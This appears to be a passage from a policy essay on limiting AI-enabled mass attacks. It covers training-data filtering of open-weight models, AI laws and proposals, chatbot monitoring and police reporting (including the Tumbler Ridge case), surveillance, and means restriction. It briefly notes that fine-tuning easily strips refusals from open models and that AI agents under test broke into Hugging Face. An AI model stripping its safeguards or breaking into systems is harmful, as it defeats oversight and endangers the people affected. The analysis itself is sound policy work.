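O'Brien, Casper and colleagues designed the *Deep Ignorance* experiments with open models in mind. They left certain texts out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. These filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing texts, a total of 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. This is a big improvement over unlearning methods that fail after fewer than 100 examples.

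Filtering has limits, though. Someone who runs a filtered model himself can supply the missing knowledge by giving it scientific papers, although he would have to find and recognize the right ones, which a beginner may not manage. The models tested were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it had learned. Filtering offers little protection against cyberattacks, because developers want to keep their models' coding skills.

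Filtering does nothing about models that are already public, and it protects people only if developers choose to do it. Bengio and colleagues judged in November 2025 that protections for open-weight models in general were still immature. Filtering is the most promising of them for biology, and requiring every developer of a capable open model to use it would probably do more good than any rule about refusals.

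### What open release is good for

Restricting open weights would deprive many people of benefits, some of which AISI lists. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending private data elsewhere, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change or disappear if the developer stops supporting it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Experiments on open models produced much of what is known about how easily refusals can be removed.

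Defenders also use open-weight models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, which is a reason to help them catch up, but that doesn't mean they would be better off without open-weight models.

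Open models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models. With two Chinese open models, it cost $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro), though DeepSeek's model got less far. Low prices help poor universities, but they also help an attacker who wants to make a hundred attempts.

If only three or four companies controlled the most capable AI, they could decide who got to use it and on what terms, and a government could pressure them. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the damage restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. That is hard to accept without qualification, because modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according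 to Bengio and colleagues, and no developer can now recall them.

A middle position is to publish most models and hold back the few that could help substantially with a mass attack. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. This keeps most of the benefits of openness, but it depends on evaluators who can identify the dangerous models before release, because published weights can't be recalled.

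### What the laws compel

The widest-reaching law is the European Union's AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that it applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. They find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse. A voluntary code of practice, which shows developers how to comply with the Act, requires much more of them on misuse. In 2026 European lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, but not its duties for general-purpose models.

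In the United States, states have passed frontier AI laws ahead of the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 share a common template. Under the Illinois law, as summarized in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it every year, and report on each new model before deploying it. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

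Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Cooley (2026). Without an audit, the state mostly has to rely on a company's own claim that it followed its plan. The audits do not start until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

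The federal government relies mainly on promises from developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

| Instrument | What it asks for | Whom it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, security | Providers on the EU market, wherever based | European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
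| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety plan, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration | Much the same | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
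| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Much the same | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | None |

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, 200 times what Illinois can charge for a repeat violation. A rich developer could treat the American fines as a cost of doing business, though it might care more about the bad publicity.

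The state laws mostly require a company to write a plan and follow it. They do not set a level of danger above which it may not release a model. New York's legislature passed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced the ban with California's approach. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw or recall a model. That would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but an order to recall published weights would not remove the copies that already exist.

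The thresholds are a bigger gap. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which Illinois requires audits, so the law would not have required an audit of the company behind the best open-weight model of mid-2026. If its revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach the threshold in 2028. The threshold for computing power may miss such companies too. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4.7, which Z.ai released in December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train. That is less than a twentieth of the American threshold and less than half of the 10^25 at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Later models may have taken more, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough. But a law based on size will tend to miss developers who can build capable models with less money and computing power,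 and a determined individual could use those models.

The three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, as Crowell & Moring points out. But collecting a fine from a Beijing company with no offices or assets in Illinois would be harder. A state would have more success with the cloud companies that host foreign models for American customers, but somebody who has downloaded the weights doesn't need those companies.

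Even the domestic rules may not last. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a December 2025 order meant to protect developers from the cost of varying state laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the administration can challenge them in court or ask Congress to override them. A June 2026 order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Nobody can fix an open model after its release, yet the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models and apparently no open ones so far, according to The Next Web.

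### Licensing and liability

Two stronger measures are still proposals. One is licensing, under which a developer would need government permission to publish a model above a certain level of capability, and perhaps even to train it. Its appeal is that the government would act before release, since open weights can't be controlled afterward.

The main objection is that a licence to publish looks a lot like censorship. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. In July 2025 Trump barred the federal government from using models with what the White House calls "ideological biases or social agendas". That order covers only the government's own purchases, but an official with the same views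 and the power to refuse licences could keep a disfavoured model from everyone. American law already has a partial answer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, and must go to court and prove his case to stop a film. A licensing office for AI could work under similar rules and refuse permission only on narrow grounds, such as that a model would give substantial help with biological weapons.

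Liability would let developers publish what they liked but make them pay if someone used the model to cause harm, either in every case or only if they had been careless. No official would have to predict which models are dangerous, because each developer would have a financial reason to find out. But a catastrophe can cost far more than the developer owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion publishes a model that has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. It would have a reason to spend on safety as if the danger were 100 times smaller. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, if any insurer were willing to sell it. With open weights, it can also be hard to prove which model an attacker used, and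 whether the developer or someone else had removed its safeguards.

### What an agreement with China would have to cover

Neither proposal would bind a developer in another country, and by mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China. An international agreement would need a shared test of which models are too dangerous to publish, based on what they can do rather than how much computing went into them. Governments would have to apply the test before the weights were published. They would also have to make developers guard unpublished weights against theft, since a thief could publish them. The agreement would need to add other countries as they learned to build such models, because a single country outside it could supply the models to everyone.

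Checking compliance would be harder than in nuclear arms control. Inspectors can measure uranium and count missiles, but the weights of a very large model fit on a portable drive. Inspectors could more easily watch the big data centres where models are trained, although Z.ai's efficiency suggests that a dangerous model might not have to be trained in the biggest ones.

The United States and China have so far only agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They planned another exchange by November. The channel could be valuable in an emergency, for instance if one government learned that a newly published model was helping people attack hospitals. But neither the channel nor the talks oblige either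 government to test models before release or to stop a company from publishing them.

Chinese companies release open-weight models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Webster points out that when Xi called in July for countries to "encourage open source", he immediately added a demand that AI remain secure and controllable. The government has its own reasons to restrict the most dangerous models, since anyone in China who wanted to commit mass murder could download them too.

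## Watching for dangerous users and reporting them

Refusing a dangerous request doesn't protect anyone if the user can carry out his plan without the answer. The company that runs the chatbot can also report him to the police without his consent or knowledge, giving them the conversation and usually some clue to who he is. But to find the few dangerous users, the company has to scan what everyone else types too.

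### From a flagged message to a police visit

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers and other programs scan what users write and how they behave, and flag anything that may break the rules. Trained employees then read the flagged messages along with the rest of the conversation. They can dismiss the alert, close the account or, in a small number of cases, pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The investigators rate the risk against fixed criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversation points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Most cases end earlier, with a ban that the user can appeal.

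In several recent cases the report went to the FBI, which passed it to local or foreign police. Officers may then have to identify the user, for instance by tracing an internet address, before they visit or search a home. Prosecutors decide later whether the messages were a crime.

Anthropic also combines automated flags with human review. Its current privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026. The policy lets the company disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such policies, shows that the July version introduced this wording. Anthropic could already report threats under the January version, which allowed disclosure to protect someone's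 health or safety. The July version added harm to property.

Both companies apply stricter rules when the police ask them for information. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or equivalent before it hands over what a user wrote, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. Anthropic makes a similar exception for imminent physical harm. The police may therefore need a judge's approval to read a suspect's conversation that the company could have sent them on its own initiative.

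### Eight months before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, who had been writing about gun violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) recounts that about a dozen employees reviewed the messages. Some wanted to alert the police, according to Mother Jones. The company closed the account, notified her by email and told nobody else. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself.

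In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained why the company had not told the police in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Based on what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling them. Neither Canadian nor American law required a report.

"Imminent" is an awkward test for a case like this. An attack eight months away is not imminent, yet that is when there is the most time to act. The test suits an emergency call, where officers have to decide whether to break down a door, much better than it suits the case of a troubled teenager, where someone could have visited her family, asked about guns and come back a month later.

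The ban notice was in effect a deterrent message to one person, and it met conditions that most such messages don't. She received it, it was about her own writing, and she took it in, since she later mentioned the ban to ChatGPT. But she lost only an account, and she opened another. No one outside the company contacted her, so she could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had noticed her but that nothing more would happen. The threat of prison probably wouldn't have deterred her either, because she killed herself at the end of the attack. She learned from the notice that OpenAI was worried, but nobody who could have helped or stopped her learned this.

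OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found her second account only after the authorities had released her name. Nobody can say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Canadian police said afterwards that they had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and that they had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. A report would have reached officers who had reason to take it seriously, but they already knew a good deal about her, and that had not been enough to prevent the attack.

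According to Mother Jones, OpenAI faces more than three dozen federal lawsuits in California from victims and their families. The plaintiffs allege that the company's leaders knew the shooter was planning a mass attack and that ChatGPT deepened her violent fixation. OpenAI denies the allegations. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting.

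In her letter, O'Leary says OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider the risk imminent. She says OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are.

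Global News asked exactly when OpenAI had loosened the criteria and got no answer. The date matters because, according to the letter, the work with experts began "several months ago", so the new rule may have been in place before February. If it was, OpenAI could have reopened the accounts it had recently banned, including this one, and reviewed them under the new rule, which would not otherwise have applied to them.

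### The arrests of 2026

Since then, several reports about chatbot users have reached the police.

| Place and date of the messages | Chatbot's maker | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, from March | OpenAI | Arrest, guilty plea in August, eight years' probation |
| Brazil, up to June | OpenAI | Arrest, 54 days in custody, release without charge |
| San Antonio, August | Anthropic | Arrest on a felony charge |
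| San Francisco, August | Anthropic | No arrest or charge |
| Florida, September | Anthropic | Arrest on a felony charge |
| South Korea, November | Anthropic | Home search, no explosives found, charges under consideration |

The evidence is strongest in the first case. Darren Zhou told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill, according to a Palm Beach Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. There was also evidence beyond the chat, as the woman reportedly told police that he had stalked and harassed her after they separated, according to Asianet Newsable. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026, in Korean) reports that Zhou had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer later said he owned none. His plea establishes that he made threats, but not that he would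 have carried them out.

The Florida woman arrested in September had written to Claude that she would attack the local sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Tom's Hardware checked court records, which show a charge dated 30 September. According to RMF24's Polish report *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, she described Claude as a kind of diary and denied intending to attack anyone. Florida law covers written threats that another person may be able to view. The sheriff saw her messages only after Anthropic passed them on, so her lawyers may argue that she had threatened nobody. The prosecution could reply that Anthropic's employees had read the messages and count as other people under the law.

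The Brazilian case is the hardest to judge. Investigators believed that a 36-year-old man planned to kill his eight-year-old son by 20 June, and arrested him on 19 June. Daily Pakistan reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his home. His lawyer says the conversations were never serious. A court released him on 13 August because the investigation was taking too long, but ordered electronic monitoring and barred him from contacting his son. OpenAI had given the authorities his messages without ChatGPT's replies, so investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him. The report may have saved the boy's life if the man was serious, but otherwise he spent nearly eight weeks in custody over messages he didn't mean.

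Nobody knows which of these suspects would have acted. A prevented attack and a false alarm look the same afterwards because no attack happens in either case, and a suspect will probably say he was joking even if he wasn't.

The South Korean case also raises doubts about whether reporting a user leads to action quickly enough. On 24 November a man angry at Claude's replies threatened to bomb Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) says that the company contacted the FBI immediately, but police searched his home only on 2 December, eight days later, which would have given someone with a real bomb time to use it.

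The San Francisco threat was also against Anthropic, specifically its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company is entitled to report threats against itself, but it may judge them less calmly than threats against strangers. Anthropic has not said what criteria led it to report the South Korean man, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

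### Why nearly every alert can be false

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI service has 1.2 billion users and that 100 of them are planning a mass attack. A detector catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, which would be remarkably good. The two kinds of alert are then:

100 × 0.99 = 99 true alerts

1,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 120,000 false alerts

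Only about one alert in 1,200 is correct because harmless users vastly outnumber dangerous ones, as with the filters behind account closures. Catching every planner would add just one correct alert, so the only way to make the alerts much more reliable is to flag fewer innocent people.

| Innocent users wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
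| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 120,000 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99 | 1,200 | 8% |
| 1 in 12 million | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Monitoring is still useful under this calculation, though people often conclude otherwise. Reading all 120,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for eleven people, which is little work for finding 99 planned massacres. But an alert is not grounds for an arrest. If the police raided every flagged home, they would frighten about 1,200 innocent households for each planner they found.

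Real monitoring also covers dangers much more common than mass attacks, such as threats to a former partner. If 10,000 users were planning violence of some kind, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alerts alongside the 120,000 false ones, so about one in 13 alerts would be correct.

### What human reviewers can repair

A person can often see at once that a flagged message comes from a novelist or from someone discussing the news. Suppose that reviewers correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the false alerts and keep 90 per cent of the true ones. Of the 120,099 alerts, about 1,200 false ones and 89 true ones would remain. If a second team reviewed those equally well, about 12 false and 80 true alerts would remain, so most of the people reported to the police would be planning an attack.

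That result is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the second team makes different mistakes from the first. Both teams read the same words, so if a man in a rage writes a convincing threat that he doesn't mean, both may well believe him. Reviewers also can't tell from the text whether a gun exists, as Zhou's case shows. They can't catch anyone the software missed, and each stage misses some of the real planners. In this example 20 of the 100 escape notice, as does everybody who uses another service or runs an open-weight model.

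In the Tumbler Ridge case, about a dozen people read the messages and disagreed about what to do. Reading more might not have settled the disagreement, because they had to decide how much risk justifies calling the police. A lower threshold catches more people planning violence but also sends police to more harmless people. OpenAI's looser reporting criteria presumably do both, but it is hard to tell to what extent without figures on how many people it reports and how those cases end.

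Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) provides rare data on how often a company reverses its bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals, and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 per cent of the number of appeals. The bans covered every kind of violation. The figures show that tens of thousands of bans were mistaken, but not the total, because most banned users never appealed. A company can easily reverse a mistaken ban, but if it mistakenly reports a user to the police, nobody can undo a search that follows.

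### What friends and classmates know

Before chatbots, police mostly learned of a planned attack because somebody had talked. Nearly half of the mass shooters studied by Jillian Peterson, James Densley and colleagues had told someone about their plans. A 2002 study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks. In 81 per cent of them, at least one other person, nearly always a friend, classmate or sibling, knew that the attacker was considering or planning it. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly alone, and found that 64 per cent had told friends or relatives what they intended to do.

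People who notice worrying behaviour often don't report it. In the FBI's study of 63 active shooters, someone who had noticed such behaviour told the police in 41 per cent of cases, while in 54 per cent at least one person who had noticed did nothing. Presumably they often thought he wasn't serious, and usually such people aren't. A worried friend needs to know how often someone who talks about an attack goes on to carry one out, but the studies only show how often attackers talked beforehand.

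Threat assessment teams try to work out whether a person is likely to become violent. A school's team might include a psychologist, an administrator and a police officer. They distinguish making a threat from posing one, since plenty of people threaten violence in anger, and some dangerous people never threaten anyone. The team talks to the person, and to parents and teachers. They ask whether he has a grievance, has tried to get a weapon or has visited a possible target, and whether his life is getting better or worse. Then they choose a response, which might be counselling, help with a problem at home, or asking his parents to lock up their guns. They can keep in touch for months, so they don't have to wait until an attack is imminent, though the police can still arrest him if it is.

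There is some evidence that such teams can tell serious threats from empty ones. Dewey Cornell and colleagues studied 1,865 cases from 785 schools in Virginia, the first American state to require these teams. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher when the team had judged it serious. But the data came from a survey that the teams filled in, and some may have remembered a threat as serious because they knew what had happened next. Most of the threats were also far less grave than a massacre.

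Such a team starts with much better odds than a company that scans every user. Suppose that friends and teachers report 1,000 people, five of whom are planning an attack. If the team recognizes 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the others, about one suspicion in 12 is correct. The team makes far more mistakes per person than the imaginary detector, but its suspicions are 100 times as likely to be right because friends and teachers have already screened out nearly all the harmless people.

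Someone who once would have told a friend about a plan to kill may now tell only a chatbot. The company then knows about the plan, but it can't ask his family about his recent behavior. It could report him to a threat assessment team rather than directly to the police, or alert someone close to him. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Both features are meant for users who need support, and a person planning murder is unlikely to name a contact.

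### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

A determined individual who tells no one and uses no commercial chatbot avoids all of these methods. Bostrom argues that if a technology let such a person destroy a city with ordinary materials, governments would need "preventive policing", meaning surveillance close enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. Even certain punishment would not deter what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

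Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view or send a drone. The system would blur intimate body parts and hide identities until an investigation needed them. He calculates that, at about $140 a year per person, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

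The argument is most persuasive on timing. The system would take many years to build, but someone could publish a dangerous discovery tomorrow and leave only days or even hours to respond. A government that waited until the danger was obvious would be too late. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

His argument for surveillance depends on how likely it is that a weapon this easy to make will appear. He doesn't claim that the case for surveillance outweighs the case against it, and he lists several dangers himself, including that surveillance could protect a despotic government from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views.

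### Errors, abuse and lost trust

Even very accurate surveillance would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million would put about 8,000 people in the residual. If the imaginary detector from the earlier example watched everybody, it would flag about 7,900 of them and 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 innocent people for each member of the residual. Bostrom imagines that the public might accept locking people up at that ratio after a few cities had been destroyed.

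People also behave differently when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when the public learned how much internet traffic the American government was monitoring. Almost none of the readers who stayed away can have been terrorists. They were presumably students, journalists and curious people who avoided reading about an important subject.

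Abuse of power is a more serious objection, because a government could turn the system against the public it is supposed to protect. In the 1960s the FBI tapped Martin Luther King's telephones, officially to look for communist influence. It collected details of his private life and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Bostrom wants surveillance used only to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the cameras would record everything else too, and a later government could use them to enforce a different list of forbidden acts. Leaving the system switched off would do little to prevent this, as Bostrom partly concedes.

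Milan Ćirković's objection that surveillance may radicalize otherwise harmless people also applies here. Chatbots already face a more practical objection, that users who fear being reported may stop confiding in them. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report some to the police. If people in distress keep quiet for fear of a police visit, nobody gets the chance to calm them down or send them to a doctor. The more careful plotters will move to software that no company monitors.

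Psychotherapy offers a rare test of this worry. After a California court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case in the 1970s that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten, many states required therapists to warn potential victims. Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory warnings increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that violent patients had avoided treatment or that therapists had avoided taking them on. Many other things affect murder rates, so a single comparison of states can't firmly establish this effect, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

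### Should the law require a report?

American law allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency but does not require it to. According to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic in Ottawa, Canadian companies can also decide for themselves and face no enforceable consequences if they get it wrong. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes a complaint that it shouldn't take a minister's meeting with executives to find out the companies' safety policies.

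Van Dort proposes a duty to report threats of violence, modelled on the American rules about child abuse material. Under those rules, a provider that learns of such material must report it to a national tipline as soon as reasonably possible, and the largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 if they fail to. A similar tipline for threats of violence would pass each report to independent experts, who would decide whether to involve the police. Companies would no longer have to make that decision alone, and the experts would filter out some false alarms. Van Dort admits that the law might not have settled a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was unclear.

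The comparison with reporting child abuse images is weaker than it looks, because there is no database of known threats. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to that tipline in the first half of 2026, and 84 per cent of them came from software that matches files against known illegal images. Each threat is a new piece of writing, and a reviewer has to guess what its author intends.

A law requiring companies to report threats could also encourage them to search too little or report too much. The child abuse law punishes providers for failing to report what they know about but does not require them to search for it, so a company under a similar law on threats could protect itself by looking less carefully. A company that did look would have good reason to report almost everything, since it would be penalized for missing an attacker but not for causing an unnecessary police visit. Some of the 120,000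 false alerts would then reach the tipline. The Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that the volume of child abuse reports already made it hard for police to pick out the urgent ones. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring companies to publish how many people they report and how many of those reports turn out to be justified.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly when they come across a serious threat to someone's life or safety. This requirement may not apply to most private conversations with a chatbot, and Anthropic says only certain features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. In Canada, two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge attack, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in a planned law on online harm. In the United States, Senator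 Maggie Hassan wants AI companies to report illegal activity to the police.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposes criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that these companies could face heavy fines, a court-appointed monitor or suspension in the state. The plan would not directly require anyone to report users, but companies that feared prosecution would probably report more of them. Florida's legislators cannot consider the plan before March 2027 unless the state calls a special session.

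## Controlling dangerous materials and strengthening defences

If someone plans an attack alone, using an AI model on his own computer, no company will have anything to report. But he may still have to buy materials, and he has to get past whatever protects his victims. *Means restriction* is the attempt to prevent an act by making its tools or materials harder to get. It can work on someone who can't be persuaded, because suppliers can refuse to sell to him even if he still intends to attack.

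The gain from controlling materials can be large when an attack has several stages. Suppose an attacker has to design a weapon, obtain the materials and make the weapon work, and has a 20 per cent chance of managing each. His chance of managing all three is 0.8 per cent. If an AI model made the design certain to succeed, his overall chance would rise to 4 per cent. If controls then cut his chance of obtaining the materials from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, his overall chance would fall to 0.4 per cent, half what it was before he had the model. These numbers are invented, and they leave out displacement, which is the possibility that he would switch to a weapon that needs different materials. Two natural experiments show how much displacement can vary.

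### How British gas became safer

Until the 1960s most British homes burned gas made from coal, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. The gas industry then moved to cheaper gas that contained less of it, and later to natural gas, which contains none. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales in 1963 and for almost none by 1975. Total annual suicides fell from 5,714 to 3,693 over the same period, while suicides in most other European countries kept increasing.

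These figures imply that the annual number of gas suicides fell by about 2,290, while the annual total for all methods fell by 2,021. Suicides by other methods therefore rose by roughly 265 a year, so displacement would have cancelled about 12 per cent of the benefit. That estimate may be too high, because some of the rise might have happened anyway.

Clark and Mayhew's conclusion that blocking an opportunity does not cause displacement, even for deeply motivated acts, is too strong. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already found that suicides by other methods had generally increased, markedly so in some groups. Scotland's experience was much less encouraging than England's. According to *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, the rate of gas suicides there fell by 95 per cent between 1962 and 1975, but the rate for all methods fell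 by only 10 per cent. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, cite a review of 13 countries that made domestic gas safer. Suicides by other methods rose in eight of them, fell in two and did not change in three.

Bans on highly hazardous pesticides have a more consistent record. In the better studies that Steeg and colleagues report, total suicide rates fell by 7 to 45 per cent after a ban. Some people in Sri Lanka switched to another method, but *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* describes the increase in suicides by other methods as small compared with the fall in poisonings.

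*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* gives two reasons why limiting access can save lives. A suicidal crisis is usually short, so someone who can't act at once may never try again. If they do turn to another method, it may be less deadly.

The argument about short crises does not apply well to a person who has spent a year planning mass murder. A month's delay would matter little to him, although a longer search for materials would bring him into contact with more people who might become suspicious. The argument about less deadly substitutes applies much better, because very few weapons can kill thousands of people.

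### What hijackers did after 1973

In early 1973, American airports began to screen all passengers with metal detectors and inspect their hand luggage. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist William Landes estimated that without the screening, and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been between 41 and 67 more hijackings over the next four years. Only 11 took place, so by his estimate the screening and the higher risk of capture together prevented about four fifths or more of the hijackings that would otherwise have occurred.

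Many hijackers of that period wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba and were not necessarily determined. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, therefore looked at terrorists separately. They found from worldwide records that new hijacking attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and posted police at checkpoints. But the security policies they studied significantly reduced only hijackings by people who were not terrorists. This is what one would expect if determined people are harder to deter, though it does not prove that screening stopped no terrorists.

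Terrorists also had other ways to attack. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes terrorists as replacing hijackings with other complicated attacks one for one. A review of five studies, summarised by CrimeSolutions, found that tighter airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings and about seven more attacks of other kinds in each period studied, and the combined change was not statistically significant.

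This evidence is old and rather thin. Public Safety Canada reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) dispute that displacement is inevitable and point out that crime prevention often reduces crime in places it did not target. Still, terrorists resemble a planner of mass murder more closely than people in a suicidal crisis do, and many of them apparently switched to other kinds of attack.

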